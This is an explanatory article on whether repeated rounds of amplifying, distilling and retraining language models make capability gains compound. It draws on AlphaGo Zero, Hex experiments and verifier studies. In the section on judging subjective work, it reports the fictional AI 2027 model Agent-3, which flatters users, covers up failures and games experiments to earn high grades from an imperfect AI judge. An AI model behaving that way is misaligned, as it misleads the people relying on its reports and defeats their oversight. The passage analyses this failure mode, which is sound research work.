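# Repeated cycles of training, distillation and retraining: do the gains in AI capability compound?

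## The cycle of training, distillation and retraining, and the claim that its gains compound

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Its developers can usually use extra computation to get better answers than it gives by default. They can let it reason at greater length, run it many times on one question and keep the best result, or give it tools such as a code interpreter. Because language models learn from text, developers can train a new model on these better answers, so that it gives similar ones without the extra computation. They can then apply the extra computation to the new model and repeat the cycle.

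One pass through this procedure is a cycle, or round. Some researchers and forecasters think that repeating it could raise the abilities of AI systems quickly, perhaps much faster than the older method of training bigger models on more human text. Most of them concede that the gains might run out after a few rounds. If each round brings a larger gain than the one before, the gains compound, but if the gains shrink, the systems' abilities approach a ceiling, which could be low or very high.

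### How developers build and run a model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step, so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, puts a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at roughly a trillion parameters, ten trillion tokens of pretraining text and a thousand tokens per answer.

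Post-training is all the training a developer gives the base model after pretraining. Some of it teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores each complete attempt (called a rollout), and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier can be the rules of a game, a set of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a known correct answer or another model. Post-training used to be a small part of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, and the "reasoning" models that followed (o1, o3 and GPT-5) to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model.

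Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is called inference computation. The amount depends on how many parameters the model has, since each token needs a pass through them, and on how many tokens the model writes. A compact model has fewer parameters, so it needs less computation per token. Letting a model write more tokens before answering takes more computation but often improves the answer.

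Amplification means spending extra inference computation on a fixed model to get better answers. In the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times more inference computation is worth between three and ten times more pretraining, though the benefit often levels off after a few such tenfold increases. Distillation instead trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be a larger model or an amplified system. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher is given extra time or information.

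To make training data once, a developer could afford to use a thousand times the usual number of tokens on each answer, though doing so for every customer would be far too expensive. By Ord's rough estimates, using that many tokens on each of a million problems would generate a trillion tokens, a tenth as many as in the pretraining text.

### Three versions of the cycle

The best-documented version of the cycle comes from AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted to train systems more capable than their human teachers without giving them a crude score to maximise. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) starts from a "weak" model that answers quickly and not especially well. The developer calls it many times to produce a single, more considered judgement, for example by having it break a question into pieces, answer them separately and combine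 the results. Training then teaches the model to reach that judgement in a single step. A better model also makes the amplified system better, so the model, as Christiano puts it, "chases this moving target". His working example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which reached superhuman play through repeated rounds of search and imitation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets the scheme out formally as a way to build a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. The general pattern is called iterated distillation and amplification.

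Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a fixed point, where the compute-intensive procedure no longer changes the model's answer and there is nothing left to distil. How capable the model is at that point depends on the amplification method. In the discussion under the post, he also granted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than his own scheme is in general, and more likely to be stable. Every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play, but a system that answers questions by consulting itself has no such result to check its answers against.

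Another version of the cycle alternates between large and compact models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, sketched it in a July 2024 post that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy argued that pretraining makes models memorise the internet, because the text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts. Models therefore have to get larger before they can get smaller, since it takes a large model to rewrite the training data into a better form. He called this a "staircase of improvement", in which each model helps to generate the data for the next. The process ends with a "perfect training set", on which even GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, would become strong, though perhaps a little weak in chemistry. Karpathy describes the benefit as making good models small, and doesn't claim that large ones improve without limit.

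In January 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described a version of this cycle in which the gains grow with each round. Willison (2025) quoted the core of the comment, in which Gwern argued that a company builds a model like o1 mainly to produce training data for its successor, and less to sell access to it. Each problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 tries many wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train on the clean transcript. Gwern imagined datacentres spending nearly all their time on search, since the training that follows needs little compute by comparison. The company would keep its strongest model for internal use and serve customers with small models distilled from it. It is uncertain how far OpenAI built o3 this way, which Ord mentions as something that reports suggest.

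The simplest version does not use a larger model. A model makes many attempts at each problem in a set, a verifier discards the failures, the model trains on the remaining attempts, and the process repeats. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of AI development, describes an extreme case in which a model called Agent-2 never finishes training because the company updates its parameters every day on data produced by the previous day's version.

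These versions overlap. Making many attempts and keeping the best is a kind of amplification, and Ord notes that the student may be a fresh model or the old one with further training. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence. When a model trains on its own selected answers, any improvement has to come from the extra computation and the verifier, so an experiment can isolate it. In the staircase version, developers usually also train the next large model with more chips, more human data and better methods, so comparing a commercial model with its successor is little help in judging how much the predecessor's data contributed.

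### The argument for compounding

Gwern, Ord and the *AI 2027* team reason from much the same premises, which are easier to judge one at a time.

The argument begins with the claim that extra computation improves a fixed model's answers, which is its best supported part. Ord reproduces an OpenAI chart in which o1's score on a hard mathematics test rises as the model gets more computation per question. Gwern repeats a stronger claim from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that a fairly short but effective search can make a network perform as well as a network hundreds or thousands of times larger. Gwern also thinks that the returns from search diminish quickly, and that beyond some point a developer needs a smarter model to guide the search because more searching with the old one is wasted. This limits how much search can improve a fixed model, and Gwern takes it as the reason to retrain.

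The next step is to separate the good answers from the bad. This is often easy in mathematics and programming, where Ord proposes generating many proofs and programs and keeping the best as pretraining data for the next base model. For writing, he suggests producing many essays, editing them several times, and scoring them for originality, insight and absence of detectable errors. He says only that this "may be possible", and he is right to be tentative, because scoring essays is a matter of judgement.

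The student must also be able to learn the improved answers without repeating the computation that produced them. Ord notes that in Go, the new network is weaker than the old network plus search but stronger than the old network alone, which is enough for a gain. There must be some limit to how much a language model can learn this way, because it does a fixed amount of computation per token and can't compress an arbitrarily long chain of reasoning into an immediate reply.

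So far this argument explains only one improvement. For gains to compound, amplification has to keep working about as well on each improved model as it did on the original. AlphaGo Zero shows that this can happen for a long time in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. For language models, Ord and Gwern reasoned mostly by analogy. Gwern also relied on the sudden optimism of OpenAI employees, which he compared to watching AlphaGo's rating climb. Staff enthusiasm is weak evidence, and Gwern acknowledged this in an edit, where he said he was trying to work out what the employees believed and did not himself think that OpenAI was about to achieve human-level general AI.

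For sustained improvement to be fast and important, two more premises must hold. First, each round must be quick, and Ord expects it might take substantially less time than the gap between major pretraining runs. Second, the gains must spread beyond the tasks that supplied the training data. Earlier self-improving systems mastered a single game or narrow skill but could not extend their gains to other tasks. Ord thinks a language model could credibly learn to improve its general intelligence because it starts with some competence at nearly everything.

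Gwern's main reservation is about that last premise. Until there is real "far transfer", meaning skill that carries over to quite different kinds of task, he thought o1-style training might be like reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots pleasant to use. It would raise benchmark scores once and surprise everyone, and progress would then continue at its usual rate. This could happen even if every other premise were true, since a model could improve steadily at competition mathematics for many rounds without getting any better at running a company.

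Ord lists several ways the process could fail. It might plateau quickly, or need a rapidly growing number of parameters to absorb each new round. Each step could take too long, there could be too many steps, or the engineering could take years. In his October 2025 revision, he adds that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on language models, which "should give pause", and that it might work in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere, leaving systems superhuman in a few new fields and ordinary in the rest. Of these, only the early plateau is a claim that the gains stop. The demands for parameters, time and engineering are practical obstacles, which money and patience can sometimes overcome.

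A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord was more pessimistic about reinforcement learning, one of the cycle's main tools. He estimates from OpenAI's charts that a developer must increase reinforcement learning computation 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference computation. By this estimate, training a model to do without longer thinking takes a much larger proportional increase in computation than letting it think longer. The estimate relies on a few published graphs for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so it describes the methods of 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

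### Judging work that has no right answer

*AI 2027* contains the most explicit version of the cycle. It uses Amp(M0) to mean a model M0 given more time, tools, parallel copies and other AIs to consult, together with an equally intensive process for picking out the best results. Distillation then trains a new model, M1, by reinforcement learning to reach the same results faster, and the procedure repeats. *AI 2027* accepts that early forms of this had worked for years only on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where some ground truth was available. It adds the premise that models then become good enough at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, to open most of the economy to the cycle.

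The scenario gives little argument for this step, though much depends on it. If a model's own judgement replaces the software tests, its mistakes pass into the training data, and later rounds can teach models to produce whatever the judge rates highly. The scenario seems to include this danger, since its Agent-3, the product of this training, flatters users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. Agent-3 may have learned real skill from an imperfect judge, or it may mainly have learned to get high grades, and the judge would have trouble telling these apart. The premise therefore requires models that grade well on average and continue to do so when another model is training against their grades.

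*AI 2027* also describes two feedback processes that run side by side. In the cycle, copies of Agent-2 in huge datacentres write synthetic training data while other datacentres update the model on it. In the research loop, thousands of AI researchers look for better algorithms. *AI 2027* measures the loop's effect with a progress multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The cycle feeds better data into a given training method, while the research loop changes the method. The two affect each other, since in the story the AI researchers find an efficient way to run the cycle, and the resulting model is a better programmer. But either could speed up while the other stalled. People often confuse them, and using "recursive self-improvement" for both adds to the confusion. Ord applies the term to the cycle, with an "arguably",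 and treats the mathematics of the research loop in a separate paper.

### The gain ratio

The gain ratio measures whether gains compound. It is the gain from one round divided by the gain from the previous round, on a stated scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first round adds 10 units of ability. If the ratio of each gain to the previous one stays at 0.5, the next three rounds add 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the total never passes 20. If the ratio stays at 0.9, the limit is 100. (For a first gain g and a constant ratio r below 1, the limit is g / (1 − r).) If the ratio is exactly 1, every round adds another 10, so the total grows linearly without limit. If it stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the gains compound in the strict sense.

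A ratio below 1 can still produce a large total gain. At 0.9, the total approaches ten times the first gain. It is also hard to distinguish ratios just below 1 from those just above it in a short experiment. After three rounds, a ratio of 0.9 has produced 27.1 units and a ratio of 1.1 has produced 33.1, a gap that noise in a test could hide. After thirty rounds, the totals are about 96 and 1,645. Real ratios may not stay constant either, so even a well-measured ratio for the early rounds is only weak evidence about the later ones.

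The words "on a stated scale" do a lot of work in the definition. Accuracy on a test can't pass 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink eventually, whatever is happening to the underlying ability. Ord takes the straight stretches in OpenAI's charts to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit curves of that levelling-off shape to reinforcement learning runs, in a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Take an invented model that scores 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% over two rounds. The verdict depends entirely on how one writes down the same three results:

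| Scale | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of times the error rate has halved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Logarithmic scales can mislead in the opposite direction. They count multiplications, such as doublings in the length of task a model can handle or tenfold increases in the computation needed to match the model. Steady gains on a logarithmic scale are exponential on the raw scale. For example, if a model progresses from one-hour tasks to two-hour and then four-hour tasks, its gain ratio is 1 when measured in doublings and 2 when measured in hours.

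Suppose the first round is worth ten times more computation, and each later round is worth half as many powers of ten as the one before. The total can then never exceed 100 times the starting point. On the raw scale, though, the model goes from 1 to about 10, 32, 56 and 75, with gains of 9, 22, 25 and 19. The second gain is more than twice the first, and the gains don't start to shrink until the fourth round, so anyone who stopped measuring after three would report compounding even though the process was already slowing down.

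The ratio also leaves out how much time and money each round takes. If every round needs ten times the computation of the last, the cycle will soon become unaffordable, even with a steady ratio of 1. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up reinforcement learning roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it started from almost nothing. He estimates that the next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly predicted that reasoning training could grow tenfold every few months only until it took up most of the budget. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training computation as a whole, around fourfold a year. If distillation depends on reinforcement learning, as it does in *AI 2027*, these rising costs could stop the cycle even if its gain ratio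 stayed at 1.

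## AlphaGo Zero: the cycle from first round to plateau

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is the clearest case of the cycle running from its first round until further rounds stopped helping. It started from random play and used no human games. Its plateau is as useful to study as its improvement, because the ratings show which step of the cycle stopped working.

### One round, step by step

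AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which player will win. The network's parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are useless.

Monte Carlo tree search improves on the network's predictions. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position, one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, and at every branch it favours moves that have led to good positions so far, moves to which the network gives a high probability, and moves it has seldom tried. When the path reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and uses the network's estimate of the winner to update the score of every move along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move.

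Moves that keep scoring well attract more simulations, so the number of visits to a move indicates how good it is. In the notation that Neumann and Gros (2024) use in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, the search gives move a the probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

where N(a) is the number of visits to a, the sum runs over all available moves, and T is a "temperature" that the developer sets. If the search visits three moves 800, 400 and 400 times, then at T = 1 their probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 67%, and as T approaches 0 the program always plays the most-visited move.

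In each round, two copies of this amplified player play 25,000 games against each other. For every position, the program records the search's move probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's forecast of the result and p(a) is the probability it gives to move a.

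The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts. When v is 0.8, the penalty is 3.24 if the player loses and 0.04 if the player wins. The sum over moves is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it pushes the network towards the search's move probabilities, which is the distillation step. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages extreme values that fit chance patterns in the recorded games.

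The search uses the network to produce the training target π, so a misjudgement that the network and the search share will reappear in π. The rules of Go determine the other target, z, so a run of lost games can correct the misjudgement.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, compare this recipe with their own, which they developed independently, and point out two safeguards in AlphaGo Zero. A new network replaces the old one only if it wins a match between them. The program also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so the search can still find good moves that the network rates poorly. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), dropped the match and always used the latest network, according to *Planning in LLMs*, a blog post on what the AlphaGo systems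 might teach developers of language models.

The new network then guides the search in the next round. In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the improvement in each round as small. But the longest run used 29 million games over 40 days. At 25,000 games per round, that is about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes.

### The climb and the plateau

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. A separate 40-day run used a deeper network. Ord's Forethought essay gives its final Elo rating as 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. The chart in Silver and Hassabis shows AlphaGo Zero above 5,000 and AlphaGo Lee at about 3,700. A player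 rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should win about ten games for each one lost.

When it chose each move in a single pass, without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. This figure comes from Ord's account, which cites DeepMind's technical paper in *Nature*. DeepMind's announcement charts only the full program, so it can't be used to check the figure.

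The rating climbs steeply early in training and then starts to level off. The shorter run went from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half. The longer run lasted about 27 times that long and finished 1,446 points above that level, even with a deeper network. Over so many rounds, a gain ratio only slightly below 1 is enough to produce such a curve. At a constant ratio of 0.99, the gain per round falls to a tenth of the first round's gain after about 230 rounds and to a hundredth after about 460, and the total never exceeds 100 times the first gain.

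Judging by the ratings, the cycle stalled because the network stopped learning from the search, not because the search stopped improving on the network's moves. At the end of training, search still added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a gap, the network with search would be favored over the network alone by about 200,000 to 1. Amplification was still working extremely well, but by Ord's account the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose. AlphaGo Zero therefore stopped well short of the fixed point that Christiano described, where the search no longer changes the move. A likely reason is that the network does the same amount of computation for every position, and some positions need more.

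### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony and colleagues called their version expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each of two players tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The expert is the tree search and the apprentice is the network. They argued that the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice, which limits the gain from one round, and on how close the newly trained apprentice comes to the expert. When AlphaGo Zero plateaued, the expert was still far ahead, but new apprentices had stopped getting closer to it.

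Their early experiments, on a 9×9 board, measured distillation and amplification separately. They trained a network on moves chosen by a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After four batches of 100,000 moves, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had lost almost no playing strength. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Running the network made the search about half as fast, but this mattered little because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

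The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned only which move the search picked, and another learned the whole distribution of visits, as in AlphaGo Zero's loss. They predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the network trained on the distribution was stronger by about 50 Elo points, give or take 13. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit counts are similar, so training puts little weight on telling them apart and more on positions where a mistake would do more harm.

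After more rounds, networks playing without search easily beat guided searches from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament champion with a hand-made theorem prover, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The learning curves were still rising when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show where a plateau would be. The team estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation. In expert iteration, as in Gwern's description of the cycle for language models, search took most of the running time, because producing the expert's moves was far slower than training on them.

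### How much training a search is worth

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to measure how far training can replace search. A version of the Hex program MoHex plays perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could tell when a system had reached perfect play, which he could not have done with Go. On the 9×9 board, his program could learn perfect play in under three hours on a single consumer graphics card.

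Each training run followed a rough S-curve from random play to a plateau. Taking the best player at each level of training computation, Jones found that in the middle stretch a tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points. If a system follows that line and each round uses as much computation as the initial training, the next three rounds add 150, 88 and 62 points. The gain ratio is 0.59, then 0.71, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. The odds of beating the starting player begin at 1 and rise to 2.4, 3.9 and 5.7 over the three rounds, so the gains in odds grow slightly each time. The same line therefore shows diminishing returns in Elo and compounding in odds, and both patterns hold only until play is perfect.

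Jones trained all these players with searches of 64 nodes (positions in the search tree), then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes that the training search stayed fixed, so any difference between one player's scores must come from the search during play.

 

Jones found that with each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single node. For example, a player that needs 225 nodes per move to reach some rating would need 15 with ten times the training and one with a hundred times. Searching one node means playing the network's move with no lookahead.

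The extra training reduces total computation only if the player makes enough moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives a figure of about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node for one of Jones's networks. If the network stays the same size, searching 15 nodes per move instead of 225 saves about 865 million operations per move. If the original training took 10^15 operations, these savings would offset the extra training after roughly ten million moves.

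Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. He attributes the difference that remains to the fact that a search has to solve only the position in front of it, while training has to improve play across all positions. His exchange rate means that matching a hundredfold increase in search takes about 50 times more training. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimated that it took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, since Ord counted only reinforcement learning and Jones counted all training, but it suggests that matching the benefits of search takes a far smaller increase in training for Hex players than it did for language models in 2024 and 2025.

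*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar regularities in other games, with nearly identical exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, even though the two games have very different numbers of moves to choose from. A larger network doesn't always overcome a plateau like AlphaGo Zero's. In Oware and checkers, Neumann and Gros found that strength rose with network size and then fell for the largest networks. Players trained with different settings scored higher in Oware, so the ceiling of perfect play can't explain the fall there. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause is that late-game positions occur unusually often in these games. The larger networks became more accurate on those positions and less accurate on early ones, which matter more to the result.

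### What Go supplies

Go has exact rules, a result that is certain and easy to determine, an opponent that improves in step with the learner, and an unlimited supply of new positions. Most tasks have none of these. Language models could do without the exact rules and the opponent, but the argument for compounding depends on results that developers can trust and a steady supply of new problems at the right difficulty.

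Because the rules of Go are exact, the search can look many moves ahead without mistaking what position a move leads to. A comment under *Planning in LLMs* argues that this is where AlphaZero's improvement comes from. The tree of possible games contains everything in Go, so a program can in theory become arbitrarily good with only a simulator and enough computation. The comment also argues that a learned model of the game, as in the later system MuZero, can work nearly as well if the system periodically plays real games to correct the model's errors. A language model working on a proof hardly needs a simulator, because the steps written so far are the position. One planning a product launch would have to predict how customers will react, and its errors would grow with each step it looked ahead.

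The certain result of a Go game is the hardest condition to replace in other fields. According to the comment, a new language model trained entirely on a teacher model's feedback would probably find gibberish that the teacher happens to rate highly. The teacher has no equivalent of the tree of Go games, so the student has no independent source of improvement. A model can still gain by learning to reach its own best answers faster, but this saves computation without adding information about the world. Software tests and proof checkers can supply an outside result in some fields, though they also make errors or let them through.

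Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. Two copies of the same player are evenly matched at every level of skill, so the results stay informative. Against a fixed opponent, AlphaGo Zero would eventually have won every game and learned nothing more from z. A language model doesn't need an opponent, but it does need problems that it solves only some of the time. It can't tell better attempts from worse ones on problems it always solves or never solves, so as the model improves, a person or program has to keep finding harder problems that it can sometimes solve.

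New positions guard against memorisation. When DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo to predict winners from complete games, the network overfitted: it memorised those games and predicted poorly on others. As *Planning in LLMs* recounts, DeepMind largely fixed this by generating 30 million distinct positions and playing each one out. A language model also needs enough variety to prevent overfitting, though not an infinite amount. It can easily generate varied questions, but each new question helps the cycle only if something can check the answer.

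## Getting better answers than the model normally gives, and checking them

Nearly all the ways of getting better answers than a language model normally gives depend at some point on telling good answers from bad. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to do this without error, but outside games, the methods for checking answers make mistakes.

### Ways to amplify a language model

The simplest method is to run the model many times on the same problem. Language models pick each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

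pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, sixteen independent attempts give it about a 0.81 chance of solving the problem at least once. If the chance per attempt is 0.01, sixteen attempts give only 0.15, and it takes about 168 to reach 0.81. This calculation applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems on a test and never solves the rest will score 10% however many attempts it makes.

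A high pass@k is useful only if something can find the right answer among the wrong ones. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. This can work even when most attempts fail, if the wrong answers differ from one another. But if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts make that wrong answer more certain to win. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checking, cites one study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on 73% of the harder AIME 2024. Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't choose between essays.

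A developer can also spend the computation on one long attempt, in which the model works through intermediate steps and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. Tree search does this more systematically. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several next steps, rates each partial solution, and continues from the promising ones. This resembles the search in AlphaGo Zero, but the model that produces the ratings may never have been trained on reliable results for that kind of problem. Tree of Thoughts also takes many calls to the model.

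In revision, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that revision can make answers worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that self-criticism can't supply a fact the model never learned. A separately trained critic helps. Debate between several copies of a model has a similar weakness because the copies share biases, and it doesn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

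Tools bring in information from outside the model. The model can run its code, read the error message and try again, or look up a fact instead of guessing. It may still misread the error message and change the wrong line, but the message doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

### What selection does to the training data

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the incorrect ones. The correct share of the accepted answers is then

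p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 95% of the answers it accepts are correct when the model is right half the time, 69% when it is right 10% of the time, and only 17% when it is right 1% of the time. More attempts don't change these proportions. At a 1% success rate, a thousand attempts yield about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones that pass, and ten thousand attempts yield ten times as many of each. To get back to 69% at that success rate, the developer would need a verifier that accepts fewer than one in 200 wrong answers.

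So the data are worst on the hardest problems, which matter most for progress. An average can hide this. If a developer collects 100 attempts at a problem with p = 0.5 and 100 at a problem with p = 0.01, about 87% of the accepted answers will be correct overall, but most of those to the hard problem will be wrong.

Even a 17% share is far better than the model's original 1%, so training on these answers could still help. Gains in later rounds depend on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1/f, which is 20 in this example. If a student reproduces the accepted answers perfectly and the verifier errs at random each time, the student's accuracy rises from 1% to 17%, then 80%, then 99%. But if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, accuracy stays at 17% after the first round, because the student now produces only answers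 that the verifier accepts.

Real verifiers fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of rule-based checkers in which failures on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a language model can gain by checking its own answers. A model f generates answers and a verifier g, usually the same model with a different prompt, scores them. The developer then keeps the high-scoring answers or gives them more weight. If J stands for average accuracy and f[g] for the answers after this selection, the generation–verification gap is

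gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

For example, if 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 66% of the ones it approves are correct, the gap is 6 percentage points. One round of training should raise accuracy by at least this much, minus whatever the student loses in imitating the selected answers. Since a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the distance to a perfect score.

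The tests used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each problem. On mathematics, the smallest models solved some problems, but nearly all methods of checking failed to give them a positive gap. With some methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three methods of checking gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

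The gap also varied by task. On trivia questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Checking a small Sudoku puzzle should be much easier than solving it, but this only helps a model that has learned to check. The Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had almost no gap on these puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of them and had a gap of 17 points.

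The relative gap grows with scale, which favours the argument for compounding because better models seem to be better at finding their own remaining errors. But that comparison is between models with different amounts of pretraining. When Song and colleagues instead put Qwen-1.5 models through successive rounds of self-checking and retraining on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. The gain ratio was therefore well below 1, as expected if the checker kept making the same mistakes.

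The models' single answers improved over these rounds, but pass@k fell for large k, so the models had probably lost some rare correct answers. Some of the first-round improvement came from formatting. After training, the two smaller models put more of their answers in the form the test required, which raised their scores by more than selection could explain.

Mistakes also become harder to spot as the model producing them improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, paired 15 models as generators and verifiers, without showing the verifiers a reference answer. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. If 10% of answers were correct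 (p = 0.1) and the verifier accepted all of them, the fall in its rejection rate from 68% to 17% would reduce the correct share of accepted answers from 26% to 12%.

The verifier can also improve during the cycle. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, especially on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions because their own were wrong. The models tested were mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may level off at a higher accuracy.

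### Where self-improvement levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict the limit of this process from its early rounds. They measured the model's uncertainty, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to its answers. U_s is its uncertainty about ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects from several samples. They assumed that both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

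dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

Here t counts rounds of training, and α, β, k and b are constants that they fit to the data. If α is larger than β, ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones and the gap narrows. The total improvement in ordinary answers is then

α / (α − β) × (initial gap − b/k)

where b/k is the part of the gap that never closes. If α is twice β, for instance, the total improvement is twice the part of the gap that closes. A larger initial advantage for the selected answers raises the limit, and so does a verifier that improves nearly as fast as the solver.

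The equations also give a constant gain ratio, e^(−k(α−β)). For a one-billion-parameter model that had not yet received specialised mathematics training, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per round, or a gain ratio of 0.78. At that ratio, the gains from all rounds add up to about 4.6 times the gain from the first.

The curves fitted ten rounds of data well, but they don't prove that a verifier's error rate limits improvement. Sun and colleagues borrowed the equations by analogy from physics and assumed that α is larger than β. If the two were equal, the equations would give steady gains, and if β were larger, the gains would grow. The argument for compounding therefore depends on models getting better at checking at least as fast as at solving, which didn't happen in these experiments.

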